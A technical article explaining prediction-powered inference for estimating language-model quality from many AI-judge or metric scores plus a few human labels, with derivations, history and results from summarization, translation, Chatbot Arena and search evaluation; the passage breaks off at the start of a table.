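# Prediction-powered inference for estimating true quality from many proxy scores and few human labels

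## The problem and the basic correction

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is a statistical method for estimating an average from a few trusted, expensive measurements and many cheap ones that may be wrong. This situation is common in language model evaluation, where people want to know how good a model's outputs are on average. The gold label, the judgement a study treats as the truth, is usually a human rating, and a typical budget covers a few hundred of them. A program can give every output a proxy score, which is cheaper. The program may be a metric that counts words shared with a reference text, a reward model (a network that predicts human preferences), or an AI judge (a second language model instructed to grade the first). PPI averages the many proxy scores and then uses the few gold labels to correct that average.

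*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gave the method its name. Its examples came from fields such as proteomics, astronomy and ecology, where a machine-learning system predicts the result of a costly measurement. The same arithmetic applies to estimating the quality of a chatbot's answers.

### Labels alone and scores alone

Y is the gold label of an output and S is its proxy score. In the simplest case, Y is 1 if a rater accepts the answer and 0 if not. The target is the average of Y over everything the policy would produce, where a policy is a model in a given state of training with a given prompt. Evaluators can't label every output, so they label n outputs chosen at random, each with the same probability of selection. The mean of those n labels is an unbiased estimate of the target, where bias is the gap between the true value and the estimate's average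 over many repetitions of the study.

An estimate from any single sample will still miss the true value by some amount. The variance of a quantity is its average squared distance from its own mean. For the mean of n independent labels, the variance is Var(Y)/n, and its square root is the standard error, roughly the size of a typical miss. If raters accept 70% of 200 answers, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about 0.032, and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from 0.64 to 0.76. The interval's coverage is the share of repeated studies in which it contains the true value. According to the history *Sample survey theory and methods*, Jerzy Neyman showed in 1934 that with large enough samples, the share of wrong intervals across repeated studies stays within a limit fixed in advance, "whatever the unknown properties of the population".

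An interval nearly 13 points wide is little use for distinguishing two models that differ by three points. Halving its width takes four times as many labels, 800 instead of 200. In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) paid crowd workers about $0.15 to judge a summary and about $0.40 to edit one. At the lower price, one judgement on each of 10,000 outputs costs $1,500, and judging each new version of the model costs another $1,500.

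Proxy scores have the opposite defect. If 10,000 scores between 0 and 1 average 0.80, the standard error of that average is at most 0.004. But AI judges have systematic biases, so average quality may lie well outside the narrow interval around the average score. Collecting more scores narrows the interval without correcting the bias. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) observes that most work on the problem tries to remove these biases by building a better judge. The paper instead leaves the judge as it is and measures its error on a small set of human labels.

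### Adding the average residual

The residual of an output is its gold label minus its proxy score, Y − S. Evaluators know it for the n labelled outputs. For a further N outputs they know only S. The PPI estimate is

estimate = (mean of S over the N scored outputs) + (mean of Y − S over the n labelled outputs)

Let E stand for the average over everything the policy would produce. Then the estimate is unbiased in two lines:

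E[estimate] = E[S] + E[Y − S]

= E[S] + E[Y] − E[S] = E[Y]

The average score cancels whatever its value, so the argument assumes nothing about the proxy's quality. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, apply the same reasoning to social surveys, where a model predicts how people would answer. The correction is negative when the predictions run too high and positive when they run too low. For AI judges that return yes or no, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the result holds at every sample size, even with few labels.

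Take a judge whose scores average 0.80 on 10,000 outputs. On 200 other outputs, which chance picked from the same policy, its scores average 0.79 while the gold labels average 0.70. The mean residual is 0.70 − 0.79 = −0.09, and the estimate is

0.80 − 0.09 = 0.71

The judge's scores averaged 0.09 higher than the human labels on the 200 labelled outputs, so the evaluator subtracts 0.09 from the judge's average on the other 10,000. The same estimate can be written as 0.70 + (0.80 − 0.79) = 0.71, which starts with the human average and uses the scores to adjust for chance differences in which outputs were labelled. The labelled outputs scored slightly lower than the others, which suggests that they were slightly worse than usual, so the estimate moves up by 0.01. How far it should move depends on how closely the scores follow the labels. A weight on the scores, lambda, controls this adjustment,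 with 1 giving the estimate above and 0 giving the human average alone.

A constant error in the judge does not change the estimate. If every score rises by 0.10, the sum becomes 0.90 + (0.70 − 0.89), which is still 0.71. Errors that vary from output to output add noise. When N is much larger than n, the variance of the estimate is close to Var(Y − S)/n, compared with Var(Y)/n for labels alone. If the residuals Y − S have half the variance of the labels, 200 labels with the proxy give about the same precision as 400 without it. The label saving, which is the factor by which the proxy reduces the gold labels needed for a given precision, is then about two.

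The saving can also fall below one, which means that using the scores makes the estimate less precise than ignoring them. For example, if a judge scores every good answer 0 and every bad answer 1, then S = 1 − Y and the residual is 2Y − 1, which has four times the variance of Y. The estimate is still unbiased, but its standard error is double what the evaluator would get from the human labels alone.

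The correction also needs the extra scored outputs. If the judge grades only the 200 outputs that people also labelled, its average is added once and subtracted once, leaving the plain human average of 0.70. Chaganty and colleagues point out that without additional scored examples, the estimator with the best worst-case performance is the mean of the human judgements.

The correction moves the score's average only to the average gold label, so it does not remove bias in the labels themselves. If raters favour long answers regardless of content, E[Y] includes that preference, and so does a perfectly executed PPI estimate.

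### Where the estimator comes from

Survey statisticians knew this formula as the difference estimator, which Cassel, Särndal and Wretman published in 1976, long before it was called prediction-powered inference (PPI). Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, finds the two identical. Multiplying the prediction by a regression coefficient gives the generalized regression estimator, and Rosén (2000), in *Generalized Regression Estimation and Pareto πps*, finds the "embryo" of that estimator in the same 1976 work. These estimators usually take the population average of the cheap variable as known. When it is unknown, statisticians use double sampling, also called two-phase sampling, in which a large first sample supplies the cheap variable and a small second one supplies the expensive variable. *Paradigms in Statistical Inference for Finite Populations* credits Neyman with a theory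 of double sampling, and Lee and Okafor (2000), in *Double sampling for ratio and regression estimation with sub-sampling the non-respondents*, give regression estimators for such designs. In computer simulation, the same device is called a control variate, a quantity with a known average that is subtracted from a noisy estimate to reduce its variance. *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference* (2026) cites Fieller and Hartley's use of it in survey sampling in 1954, and Chaganty and colleagues applied it to machine-written text five years before PPI was named. Research on missing data arrived at the same correction through augmented inverse-probability weighting, which grew out of work by James Robins and colleagues in the 1990s. That method predicts the outcome for every case and adds the residuals of the observed cases, each divided by its probability of being observed.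 *No Free Lunch* (2025) describes PPI as the special case in which that probability is the same for every case.

Mozer complains that the PPI literature does not fully acknowledge this debt. That seems fair of much of the later work but less so of the founding paper, in which Angelopoulos and colleagues say outright that their estimator of a mean is the difference estimator. They mostly broadened the method, extending it to medians, other quantiles and regression coefficients, and allowing predictions from any black-box model.

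### What has to hold

The proof cancels one average score against another, so both must estimate the same quantity. The labelled outputs must therefore be a random draw from the policy under evaluation, as the scored ones are, and the proxy must not have been fitted on the labels used to correct it. The labelled outputs can be part of the scored pool or separate from it. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) note in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* that, with random labelling, this choice leaves the bias at zero and hardly changes the variance.

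Convenience labelling breaks the condition on sampling. If people label only the answers that users complained about, or the ones that were quick to read, the judge's error on those answers may differ from its error elsewhere, which would make the correction wrong for the full set. Song and colleagues tested a version of this on 46,418 records of house prices, for which they had both true prices and predictions from satellite images. They made expensive houses 2, 5 or 10 times as likely to receive a label, then estimated how price relates to income, night-time light and road length. Every method they tried gave biased estimates, and the bias generally grew with the strength of the selection. The estimate from labels alone was also biased, so dropping the proxy would not have solved the problem. Unequal chances of selection do not in themselves cause bias if the evaluator sets them in advance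 and weights the labels accordingly. In this experiment, selection depended on the outcome, and nothing corrected for it.

The correction can also fail in a subtler way, even when the sampling is faultless. Companies that provide language models often update them without notice, and Mozer warns that an evaluator may score the labelled outputs with one version of a judge and the rest with a later one. If the later version gives scores 0.05 higher, the large average in the worked example becomes 0.85, the correction stays at −0.09, and the estimate becomes 0.76. Labelling 2,000 more outputs and scoring them with the old judge would only make the evaluator more confident of 0.76. The evaluator can easily avoid this problem by scoring everything with one fixed version.

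If the proxy is fitted on the same labels that are used for the correction, the residuals in the labelled sample understate the size and spread of the judge's error. This happens because a model that has partly memorised its training labels makes smaller errors on those outputs than on fresh ones. Song and colleagues measured the effect on the same housing data, with regression coefficients as the target. When they trained the model on 1,000 outside records plus the 1,000 records later used for the correction, the 90% intervals were about a third as wide as those from labels alone. For three of the four coefficients, the intervals contained the true value in only 47%, 51% and 54% of 200 simulated studies, and for the fourth in 88%. When they trained the model on the outside records alone, coverage was between 88% and 97%. The overlap did little harm when the training set included 23,000 outside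 records, presumably because the model then memorised less about the 1,000 records used for the correction.

For a language model, the equivalent mistake is to train a reward model on the 200 gold labels, or rewrite a judge's instructions until its scores agree with them, and then use the same labels for the correction. Evaluators who have no other labels can use cross-fitting, in which they fit the proxy on part of the labelled set, score the rest, and rotate the parts until each labelled output has a score from a model fitted without its label. Song and colleagues regard both conditions as largely untestable from the data, so evaluators have to justify them by how they drew the sample and by a record of what went into the proxy.

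These requirements matter more when developers also train the model to raise the score. Goodhart's law is the maxim that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. In an early example from automatic summarization, Chaganty and colleagues recount how developers tuned systems to the word-overlap metric ROUGE until their scores matched those of human-written summaries, while human ratings had hardly improved. Fresh human labels on the trained model's outputs would still give an unbiased estimate of its quality, but training may weaken the correlation between score and quality that reduces the number of labels needed.

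## Scoring summaries and answers with word-overlap metrics

In 2018 the standard proxy scores for machine-written text were still word-overlap metrics such as BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR, which count the words or phrases an output shares with a reference text. Chaganty and colleagues asked how many fewer human judgements evaluators would need if they used these metrics only as control variates. They bought about 10,000 judgements on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then simulated cheaper studies by sampling from them.

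The outputs came from two tasks. In the first, four systems (this literature's word for policies) summarized CNN and Daily Mail articles in two or three sentences. Raters graded each summary from 1 to 3 for fluency, redundancy and overall quality, and edited the ones they found lacking. They judged only the language, so a fluent summary with the wrong facts could score well. In the second task, four systems answered questions from MS MARCO, a dataset that supplies up to ten paragraphs of context with each question. Raters checked the answer against each paragraph, and an answer counted as correct under the main measure if any paragraph supported it. Chaganty and colleagues tested VecSim as well as the three word-overlap metrics. VecSim converts the output and the reference into vectors and measures their similarity.

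### How disagreement between raters limits the saving

Two people often grade the same summary differently, and no metric can predict which of them will get it. Let Q be the average rating an output would receive from infinitely many raters. A single label Y is Q plus one rater's deviation from it. If A is the variance of the ratings that different people give to one output, averaged over outputs, then

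Var(Y) = Var(Q) + A

Var(Q) comes from real differences in quality between outputs, and A comes from disagreement between raters. If g is the ratio A/Var(Q), the mean of n labels has variance Var(Q)(1 + g)/n.

To use the proxy, the evaluator subtracts lambda × S from each label and adds back lambda times the average score over the large pool. The score has no connection with a rater's deviation, so the subtraction can shrink only the first term:

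Var(Y − lambda × S) = Var(Q − lambda × S) + A

The best weight is Cov(Q, S)/Var(S), the slope of a regression of quality on score. It removes a share r² of Var(Q), where r is here the correlation of the score with Q, the average human judgement, and not with a single label. The estimate then has variance Var(Q)(1 − r² + g)/n, provided the pool of scored outputs is very large (a smaller pool calls for a somewhat smaller weight). Dividing the first variance by the second gives

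label saving = (1 + g) / (1 − r² + g)

Suppose raters disagree about as much as the outputs differ, so that g = 1, and the metric has r = 0.7. The saving is then 2/(2 − 0.49), or about 1.32, so 200 labels combined with the metric give the same precision as about 265 labels alone. If raters always agreed, the saving would be 1/(1 − 0.49), or about 1.96, so disagreement removes about two thirds of the gain.

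A perfect metric (r = 1) gives a saving of (1 + g)/g, which is just 2 if g = 1. It orders and spaces all the outputs correctly, but its scores may still differ from the human scale by a constant. The evaluator has to estimate that constant from the labels, each of which includes a rater's noise.

An evaluator with one rating per output can't estimate g and r separately, but can calculate the saving from the correlation between the score and a single label. That correlation is r/√(1 + g), or 0.495 in the example, and 1/(1 − 0.495²) again gives 1.32. Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025) checked this shortcut in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* by resampling human judgements of pairs of language models. The saving they computed from the correlation matched the actual fall in variance almost perfectly, even though they had to estimate the weight from the labels.

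Chaganty and colleagues also proved that no unbiased estimator using only the labels and the scores has a smaller worst-case variance than their control-variate estimator. The worst case is over all distributions with the same Var(Q), the same A and the same covariance between score and quality. Another estimator could still do better on a particular dataset, for example if quality rises with the score along a curve instead of a line. The theorem also assumes that the covariance is known. Estimating it from the labels adds a bias that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, faster than the standard error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

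A more doubtful assumption is that raters' deviations are independent from one output to the next. Chaganty and colleagues concede that this isn't quite true, because they did not control who rated what. If one harsh rater handles a large part of the sample, that harshness does not average out as the formula requires. They suggest that modeling individual raters or choosing more adaptively which outputs to label might improve on their estimator.

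### Results on the 2018 metrics

With these metrics the label saving ranged from about 1.08 to 1.15, which reduces the cost of labelling by 7 to 13%. Both terms of the formula contributed to this small saving. The table lists the values of g that Chaganty and colleagues measured, and the label saving that a perfect metric would give at each value, (1 + g)/g.

| What the raters did | g | Ceiling on the label saving |
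|---|---|---|
| Graded a summary's fluency | 1.23 | 1.8 |
| Graded a summary's redundancy | 0.61 | 2.6 |
| Graded a summary's overall quality | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| Edited a summary | 0.36 | 3.8 |
| Judged an answer correct if any paragraph supports it | 0.95 | 2.1 |
| Judged an answer's average correctness over the paragraphs | 0.91 | 2.1 |

For most of these questions even a flawless metric would save only about half of the labels.

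Chaganty and colleagues then estimated how much each weakness reduced the saving. Each output had two or three ratings, and they used the average of these as a stand-in for a noiseless label. With noiseless labels and the existing metrics, the saving rose to between 1.42 and 1.69. When they kept the noisy labels and used the same average as a stand-in for a perfect metric, the saving was between 2.38 and 7.25. The upper part of that range can't be right as a forecast, since it lies far above every ceiling in the table, so the ceilings are the safer guide. The estimates are probably too high because the average includes the rating it is supposed to predict, and so shares some of that rater's noise, which a real metric could not do.

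An evaluator with a fixed budget cannot get the benefit of noiseless labels by paying several people to rate each output. Three ratings per output cut A to a third, but they also cut the number of labelled outputs to a third. The formula's disagreement term therefore stays the same, and its term for differences between outputs triples. Collecting one rating each on more outputs is always better, so any reduction in g has to come from asking questions that people answer more consistently.

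When raters edited a summary and the label was the amount of editing it needed, g fell to about a third of its value for overall grades. For one summarizer scored with VecSim, the label saving rose from 1.06 to 1.15. But an edit cost about 2.7 times as much as a grade. Relative to the spread of true quality, one edit has a variance of 1.36 and one grade a variance of 2, so an evaluator needs about two thirds as many edits as grades for the same relative precision. Even after the metric's contribution, editing costs roughly 1.7 times as much for that precision. Editing also measures something different from a grade, and Chaganty and colleagues warn that a new question changes the quantity under study. Two of their other observations cost less to apply. Raters who had to edit the summaries they marked down also graded more consistently, and a three-point scale produced less disagreement than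 a five-point one.

### Ranking systems and ranking single outputs

A saving of about a tenth seems surprising, because researchers had found that several of these metrics ranked whole systems well. On MS MARCO, the average ROUGE-L score (a ROUGE variant) followed the average human judgement from system to system, but the correlation between ROUGE-L and human judgement was only 0.31 among the individual answers of one system, fastqa.

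Most of the errors behind that low figure were correct answers that received low scores. Among 1,455 distinct answers, 304 had a ROUGE-L score above 0.5, and raters found 285 of those correct. Of the 1,151 answers with lower scores, raters found 815 correct too. A high score was therefore good evidence of a correct answer, but little could be inferred from a low score. One system correctly defined onomatopoeia in words that the reference did not use and scored 0.23. Raters also judged only 73.5% of the references themselves correct. When asked at what gestational age a mother can feel the fetus move, one system gave the reference's wrong answer, "37 to 41 weeks", and scored a perfect 1.0.

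Averaging each system's scores hides most of the error from penalizing correct paraphrases. If two systems lose points for paraphrases at about the same rate, the better one still tends to have the higher mean score, and a plot with one point per system shows a clear trend. That trend doesn't help when an evaluator uses the score as a control variate to estimate one system's quality. The error in that estimate comes from chance, because the labelled outputs may be slightly better or worse than the system's usual work. The evaluator can detect this from the scores only if they separate that system's good outputs from its bad ones. A metric that gave every output the true average quality of the system that wrote it would rank systems perfectly but save no labels, because subtracting the same constant from each label and adding it back doesn't change the estimate.

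The correlation also depends on the system being scored. Word-overlap metrics correlated more strongly with human judgement for fastqa and its variant, which mostly copy their answers from the source paragraphs, than for systems that write more freely. The saving in human labelling on one system therefore poorly predicts the saving on another.

### Machine translation in 2022

Researchers in machine translation could try the idea with better metrics and more skilled raters. Their newer metrics, such as COMET and BLEURT, are neural networks that follow human ratings of single segments (roughly, sentences) more closely than word counts do. Their raters are trained annotators who mark each error in a translation. Saldías, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *Toward More Effective Human Evaluation for Machine Translation*, combined the 2018 estimator with stratified sampling, in which the evaluator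 divides the outputs into groups and labels a number from each in proportion to its size. This prevents one kind of text from filling the sample by chance. They used documents as the groups because segments from the same document tend to be about equally hard to translate.

Saldías and colleagues used ratings of English–German and Chinese–English news translations from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual translation competition. Raters scored each segment from 0 (perfect) to 25 (worst). Each simulation predicted one rater's average score for one system, using between 5% and 50% of that rater's labels. They ran 54 simulations for each language pair, with 100 random samples at every sample size. Because the target was one rater's own average, disagreement between raters was not a separate source of error, though each rater's quirks still lowered the correlation with the metrics.

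That correlation was modest, between 0.28 and 0.41 for the ten best metrics on English–German and between 0.43 and 0.47 on Chinese–English. Translation length alone had a correlation of 0.44 on Chinese–English, higher than three of the ten metrics.

| | English–German | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample, labels only | 0.171 | 0.290 |
| Stratified by document | 0.158 | 0.250 |
| Metrics as a control variate | 0.158 | 0.246 |
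| Both together | 0.147 | 0.224 |

The figures are average absolute errors in points on the 25-point scale. Together the two methods cut the error by 14% and 23%. On fresh data from the following year, the cuts were 7% for English–German, 21% for Chinese–English and 7% for English–Russian. Because error falls only with the square root of the number of labels, achieving the same cuts by labeling more would take a proportionally larger increase in labels. If the sample is a small part of the test set, a 14% cut would take about 1.35 times as many labels, and a 23% cut about 1.7 times as many. The metrics by themselves account for factors of about 1.2 and 1.4. The rest came from grouping by document, which needs no metric.

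Grouping the segments by metric score and then applying the metrics as a control variate was barely better than using the control variate alone, because both steps use the same information. A design that assigned extra labels to the documents whose metric scores varied most did worse than plain random sampling.

Saldías and colleagues warned that a single study may gain little from the method. The error varied so much from sample to sample that the improved estimate was only slightly more likely than the plain average to be the more accurate of the two. They also tried to guarantee a maximum error with general-purpose bounds that assume nothing about how the ratings are distributed, but these were about ten times too wide. They advised using the method to improve an estimate from a fixed number of labels, rather than promising in advance that fewer labels will be enough.

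### Ranking metrics by the labels they save

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) grades metrics by the share of human labels they save when comparing two systems that translate the same segments. For each segment, the evaluator takes the difference between the two human ratings and the difference between the two metric scores. The share of labels saved is close to the squared correlation between these two differences. Gao and colleagues average it over all pairs of systems and call the result the Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio. The correlation uses the raw human ratings, so it already reflects rater noise.

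They computed the ratio on six WMT datasets from 2022 to 2024, each with 11 to 17 systems and 25 to 35 metrics. The last column of the table below gives a rough equivalent for the 2018 task of estimating one system's average. It is the square of the highest correlation that any metric reached within a single system's outputs, averaged over systems.

| Dataset | Best metric, comparing two systems | BLEU, comparing two systems | Best metric, one system's average |
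|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2022 | 15.5% | 1.3% | 29% |
| English–Russian, 2022 | 13.5% | 1.4% | 21% |
| Chinese–English, 2022 | 9.3% | 0.5% | 32% |
| English–Chinese, 2023 | 18.6% | 0.3% | 16% |
| Japanese–English, 2023 | 10.1% | 1.6% | 17% |
| Czech–Ukrainian, 2024 | 12.4% | 4.3% | 32% |

BLEU again ranked systems well but saved few human labels. On the Japanese–English data, its average scores correlated at 0.94 with the average human ratings of the systems, but using it saved only 1.6% of the labels.

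The savings are usually smaller for comparisons because a hard sentence lowers the ratings of both systems. Metrics capture much of this shared difficulty, but it cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one system's result from the other's. Using the same sentences for both systems is still the right design. Gao and colleagues found that giving each system different sentences raised the variance of a label-only comparison by 16% to 181%. On most of the datasets, using the same sentences saves more labels than the best metric does.

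To test the ratio against real savings, they drew repeated samples and counted the labels needed to detect a true difference between two systems 80% of the time. The correlation between the predicted ratio and the number of labels actually saved was between 0.86 and 0.99 across metrics. They also tried GEMBA, which prompts a language model to rate translations. Intervals built from its scores alone contained the true difference only about 30% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. Correcting them with human labels brought coverage close to 95%, and the intervals were narrower than those from labels alone.

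Very small samples remain a problem. In simulations with 20 labelled segments and no true difference between the systems, the usual test based on the normal distribution declared a difference in 7 to 12% of trials instead of the intended 5%. The evaluator has to estimate the weight and the variance from the same few labels, and the errors in those estimates make the interval too narrow. A permutation test, which flips the signs of the differences at random and recalculates the estimate each time, stayed close to 5%. Saldías and colleagues found no loss of accuracy with as few as 30 labels, but they measured the error of the estimate, not the reliability of a test.

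In 2018, the best metrics reduced the number of human labels needed to estimate one system's average quality by 7 to 13%. In later data, whose newest metrics date from 2024, the reduction is roughly 16 to 32%. These figures are only loosely comparable because the tasks and raters differ. For comparing two systems, the best metrics reduce the number of labels needed by 9 to 19%.

How much a better metric could improve on these results depends on how much the raters disagree, which Gao and colleagues did not measure. Saldías and colleagues found large disagreement when they predicted each rater's average from two other raters' ratings of the same segments. The predictions were off by 0.3 points for English–German and 0.8 for Chinese–English, and using fewer than 10% of the rater's own labels gave a better prediction. If translation raters disagree as much as the crowd workers who graded summaries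 did, with g = 1, then no metric can correlate with a single label above 0.71, and the best one in the table, at 0.57, already reaches about 80% of that limit.

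## Comparing language models with an AI judge and a few hundred human labels

An AI judge can recognise a correct paraphrase that would score poorly on ROUGE, which counts the words an answer shares with a reference. Evaluators combine the judge's scores with human labels mainly through two versions of the correction, both from 2023. PPI gives the scores full weight and adds the average residual. PPI++ uses the labels to estimate how much weight to give the scores.

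### From scores to an interval

The PPI estimate adds an average score over N outputs to an average residual over n others. The two samples are independent, so their variances add, and the variance of the estimate is

Var(Y − S)/n + Var(S)/N

The evaluator computes both variances from the data, and the 95% interval again extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, which describes averages well only in large samples, so the 95% coverage can be relied on only when n and N are large.

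Angelopoulos and colleagues tested prediction-powered inference on six scientific datasets with known answers and counted the labels needed to establish a finding. To show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, they needed 189 labels with predictions and 449 without. Across the six datasets, they needed about 1.2 to 2.5 times as many labels without predictions as with them. When they treated the predictions as true measurements, their confidence intervals missed the right answer in all six.

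Suppose now that people rate 200 chatbot answers on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.25, and a judge scores another 10,000 answers. The correlation r between score and rating is 0.7. In this section, r is the correlation with a single label, so it includes the effect of disagreement between raters. With the labels alone, the 95% interval has a margin of ±0.035. If the scores also have a standard deviation of 0.25, PPI reduces the margin to ±0.027. Without the judge, the same precision would take about 323 labels.

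That gain depends on the judge's scale. If the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.35 and their correlation with the human ratings is still 0.7, the residuals vary exactly as much as the ratings do. The estimate is then only about as precise as one from 192 human labels alone, even though it uses 200. The judge is as good as before at telling better answers from worse ones, but it exaggerates the differences, which adds noise to the estimate when its scores are used at full weight.

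### The best weight

The remedy of Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, is to multiply the scores by the weight lambda:

estimate = (mean of Y over the n labelled outputs) + lambda × (mean of S over the N scored outputs − mean of S over the n labelled outputs)

The term in the second pair of brackets averages zero, so the estimate is unbiased at any fixed weight. Its variance is

Var(Y − lambda × S)/n + lambda² × Var(S)/N

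= Var(Y)/n − 2 × lambda × Cov(Y, S)/n + lambda² × Var(S) × (1/n + 1/N)

As a function of lambda this is a parabola. Its slope is zero, and the variance smallest, where lambda × Var(S) × (1/n + 1/N) equals Cov(Y, S)/n, which gives

best lambda = Cov(Y, S) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(S)]

With an unlimited pool of scored outputs this is the regression slope from the 2018 work on word-overlap metrics. A smaller pool makes the average score itself uncertain, and the factor 1 + n/N reduces the weight accordingly. Putting the best weight back into the variance gives

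smallest variance = Var(Y)/n × [1 − r² × N/(n + N)]

In the example, the bracket is 1 − 0.49 × 10,000/10,200, or 0.520. The half-width of the interval falls from 0.035 to 0.025, which would take 200/0.520, or about 385, human labels without the judge. The result is the same for both judges above because the weight adapts to the scale of the judge's scores. It is 0.69 for the judge with the narrower scores and 0.49 for the one that exaggerates.

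The 200 human labels are worth 338 labels with 1,000 scored answers and 392 with an unlimited number. Enlarging the pool beyond 10,000 answers adds the equivalent of at most seven labels.

To compare two models, the evaluator estimates each model's average in this way and subtracts one from the other. If the two samples are independent, the interval for the difference has a half-width √2 times that of a single model's interval, or about 0.035 with the judge and 0.049 without. Distinguishing an observed difference of three points from zero takes about 280 labels per model with the judge and about 530 without.

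The covariance is unknown in practice, so Angelopoulos and colleagues estimate it from the n labelled outputs. They estimate Var(S) from all n + N outputs, put both estimates into the formula for the weight, and compute the interval as if the weight had been fixed in advance.

In a simulation with N = 10,000, each prediction was the true value plus random noise. When the noise had the same standard deviation as the true values, giving the predictions full weight did not improve on using the labels alone. By the formula, the best weight in that case is about one half, which gives about half the variance of the labels alone. When the noise had twice that standard deviation, full weight quadrupled the variance, while the tuned weight did about as well as the labels alone.

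### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Much of what people know about the relative quality of language models comes from votes. On the website Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two models and picks the better one. Each vote concerns a different pair of models, so there is no single average to estimate. The site summarizes the votes with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every language model a strength and assumes that

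probability that B beats A = 1 / (1 + exp(strength of A − strength of B))

A model that leads another by 0.4 in strength, for instance, wins about 60% of the votes between them. The usual fit picks the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely, by minimizing an average penalty over all votes. PPI++ applies the correction to this penalty. It takes the average penalty on the judge's votes, then adds the average of the human-vote penalty minus the judge-vote penalty over the comparisons that have both.

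This calculation was infeasible with the original PPI, which tested every combination of strengths on a grid. Only differences between strengths matter, so twenty models have 19 free strengths, and a grid with ten values for each would have 10¹⁹ points. PPI++ replaces the search with a single minimization.

Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *AutoEval Done Right*, tested prediction-powered inference on about 16,000 Arena comparisons among 20 models. They asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model released that year, to choose the more useful answer in each comparison. They then hid all but a small random share of the human votes, estimated the models' strengths, and repeated this for 250 random splits. Adding the judge's choices increased the effective number of human votes by 20% to 25%. With other judges and 200 human votes, the gain was 20% to 35%, so the estimates were about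 as precise as those from 240 to 270 human votes without a judge. The confidence intervals kept their intended coverage, and the estimated rankings came closer to the ranking from the full data.

A saving by a factor of 1.20 to 1.35 is modest. In the formula for an average, it corresponds to a correlation between 0.41 and 0.51. One likely reason is that visitors disagree with each other, as the raters of summaries did. A stronger judge than GPT-4o-mini might do better, but a judge that is no more accurate than the model it grades can at best halve the number of labels needed.

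Two other tests by Boyeau and colleagues show that the gain from PPI depends on the proxy and the weight given to it. For image classifiers, they used each classifier's own confidence as the proxy for whether it was right, and the estimates were as precise as if they had about 50% more labels. Tuning the weight made little difference to the precision there, presumably because the confidences were already on the right scale. For models that predict the effects of protein mutations, tuned PPI again gave the equivalent of about 50% more labels, but PPI at full weight did worse than the labels alone. Even a mediocre predictor gave the equivalent of about 10% more labels once the weight was tuned.

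All of these gains require fresh human labels for every model in the comparison. A newly released model has none, although a judge can grade it immediately. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) addresses this case with votes from a reward model that Arena trained. For each earlier model, the paper computes the gap between the win rate in human votes and in the reward model's votes, then uses these gaps to estimate how far off the reward model may be on the new model. This method replaces the random sample of labels with an assumption that the reward model's error on the new model resembles its errors on the earlier ones. Evaluators can check this assumption only when human votes on the new model arrive.

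### A separate weight for each group of outputs

An AI judge may be good at checking the capital of France and poor at assessing advice on how to cook a hamburger, but PPI++ gives its scores the same weight in both cases. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) therefore combines PPI++ with stratified sampling. It estimates a separate weight for each group of outputs, then adds up the group estimates in proportion to each group's share of the total. In simulations where the judge's bias differed between two halves of the data, ordinary PPI++ was barely better than using human labels alone, while the stratified version was much better.

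Fisch and colleagues divided real data into ten groups based on the judge's scores. One task, with 2,727 rated examples, was to estimate how often the source document fully supported a system's summary. In the best case, the judge's scores narrowed the confidence interval by about 10% without grouping and about 20% with it. On a question-answering task, grouping increased the reduction from 20% to 30%. Fisch and colleagues also report that 300 ratings of summaries with the judge gave about the same confidence as 600 without it. This is hard to reconcile with the 20% reduction for summaries, which would make 300 ratings with the judge equivalent to only about 470 without it.

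Both gains are larger than the one Saldías and colleagues found when they grouped translations by metric score and then used the metric as a control variate. This may be because a single weight fits a straight line to the relation between score and quality, whereas ten groups can follow a curve. Fisch and colleagues also gave more labels to the groups where the judge's stated confidence implied larger errors, which helped a little on the language tasks. However, this design has to be set before labeling, so it does not directly apply to labels already collected without regard to groups.

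### Labels per document and metrics per query

In search engine evaluation, a person judges whether one result suits one query, but the usual measures of quality describe the whole list of results. Precision@K, for example, is the share of a query's first K results that are relevant. If people label the first four results for each of 100 queries, they produce 400 labels, but n is 100, the number of queries. A judge that misunderstands a query is likely to err on several of that query's results, so an interval computed as if the 400 errors were independent would be too narrow.

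*PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) computes one gold value and one proxy score for each query. The gold value is the share of results that people marked relevant. For the proxy, the judge gives a probability of relevance for each result. The method then lists every possible pattern of relevant and irrelevant results, calculates each pattern's probability as if the results were independent, and uses these probabilities to average Precision@K over the patterns. Only the first K results matter, so there are 2ᴷ patterns, or 16 when K is 4. Listing the patterns for every product in a catalogue of millions would be impossible.

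Precision@K doesn't require listing the patterns, because the average over all of them always equals the mean of the K probabilities, whether or not the results are independent. For four results with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, both calculations give 0.65. The patterns would matter for other measures, such as the chance that at least one result is relevant, but Divekar has validated the method only on Precision@K, as he acknowledges in his later summary of the work, *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*.

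Divekar and Majumder tested the method on ESCI, a public collection of Amazon shopping queries. They used 30 labelled queries and 60,000 judged ones to estimate Precision@4, whose true value was 89.7%. The judges were two language models from Anthropic and Jina Turbo, an off-the-shelf model for ranking search results. The third column below shows how many labelled queries would give the same standard error without a judge.

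| Judge | Standard error, in points | Worth in labelled queries | Cost of judging |
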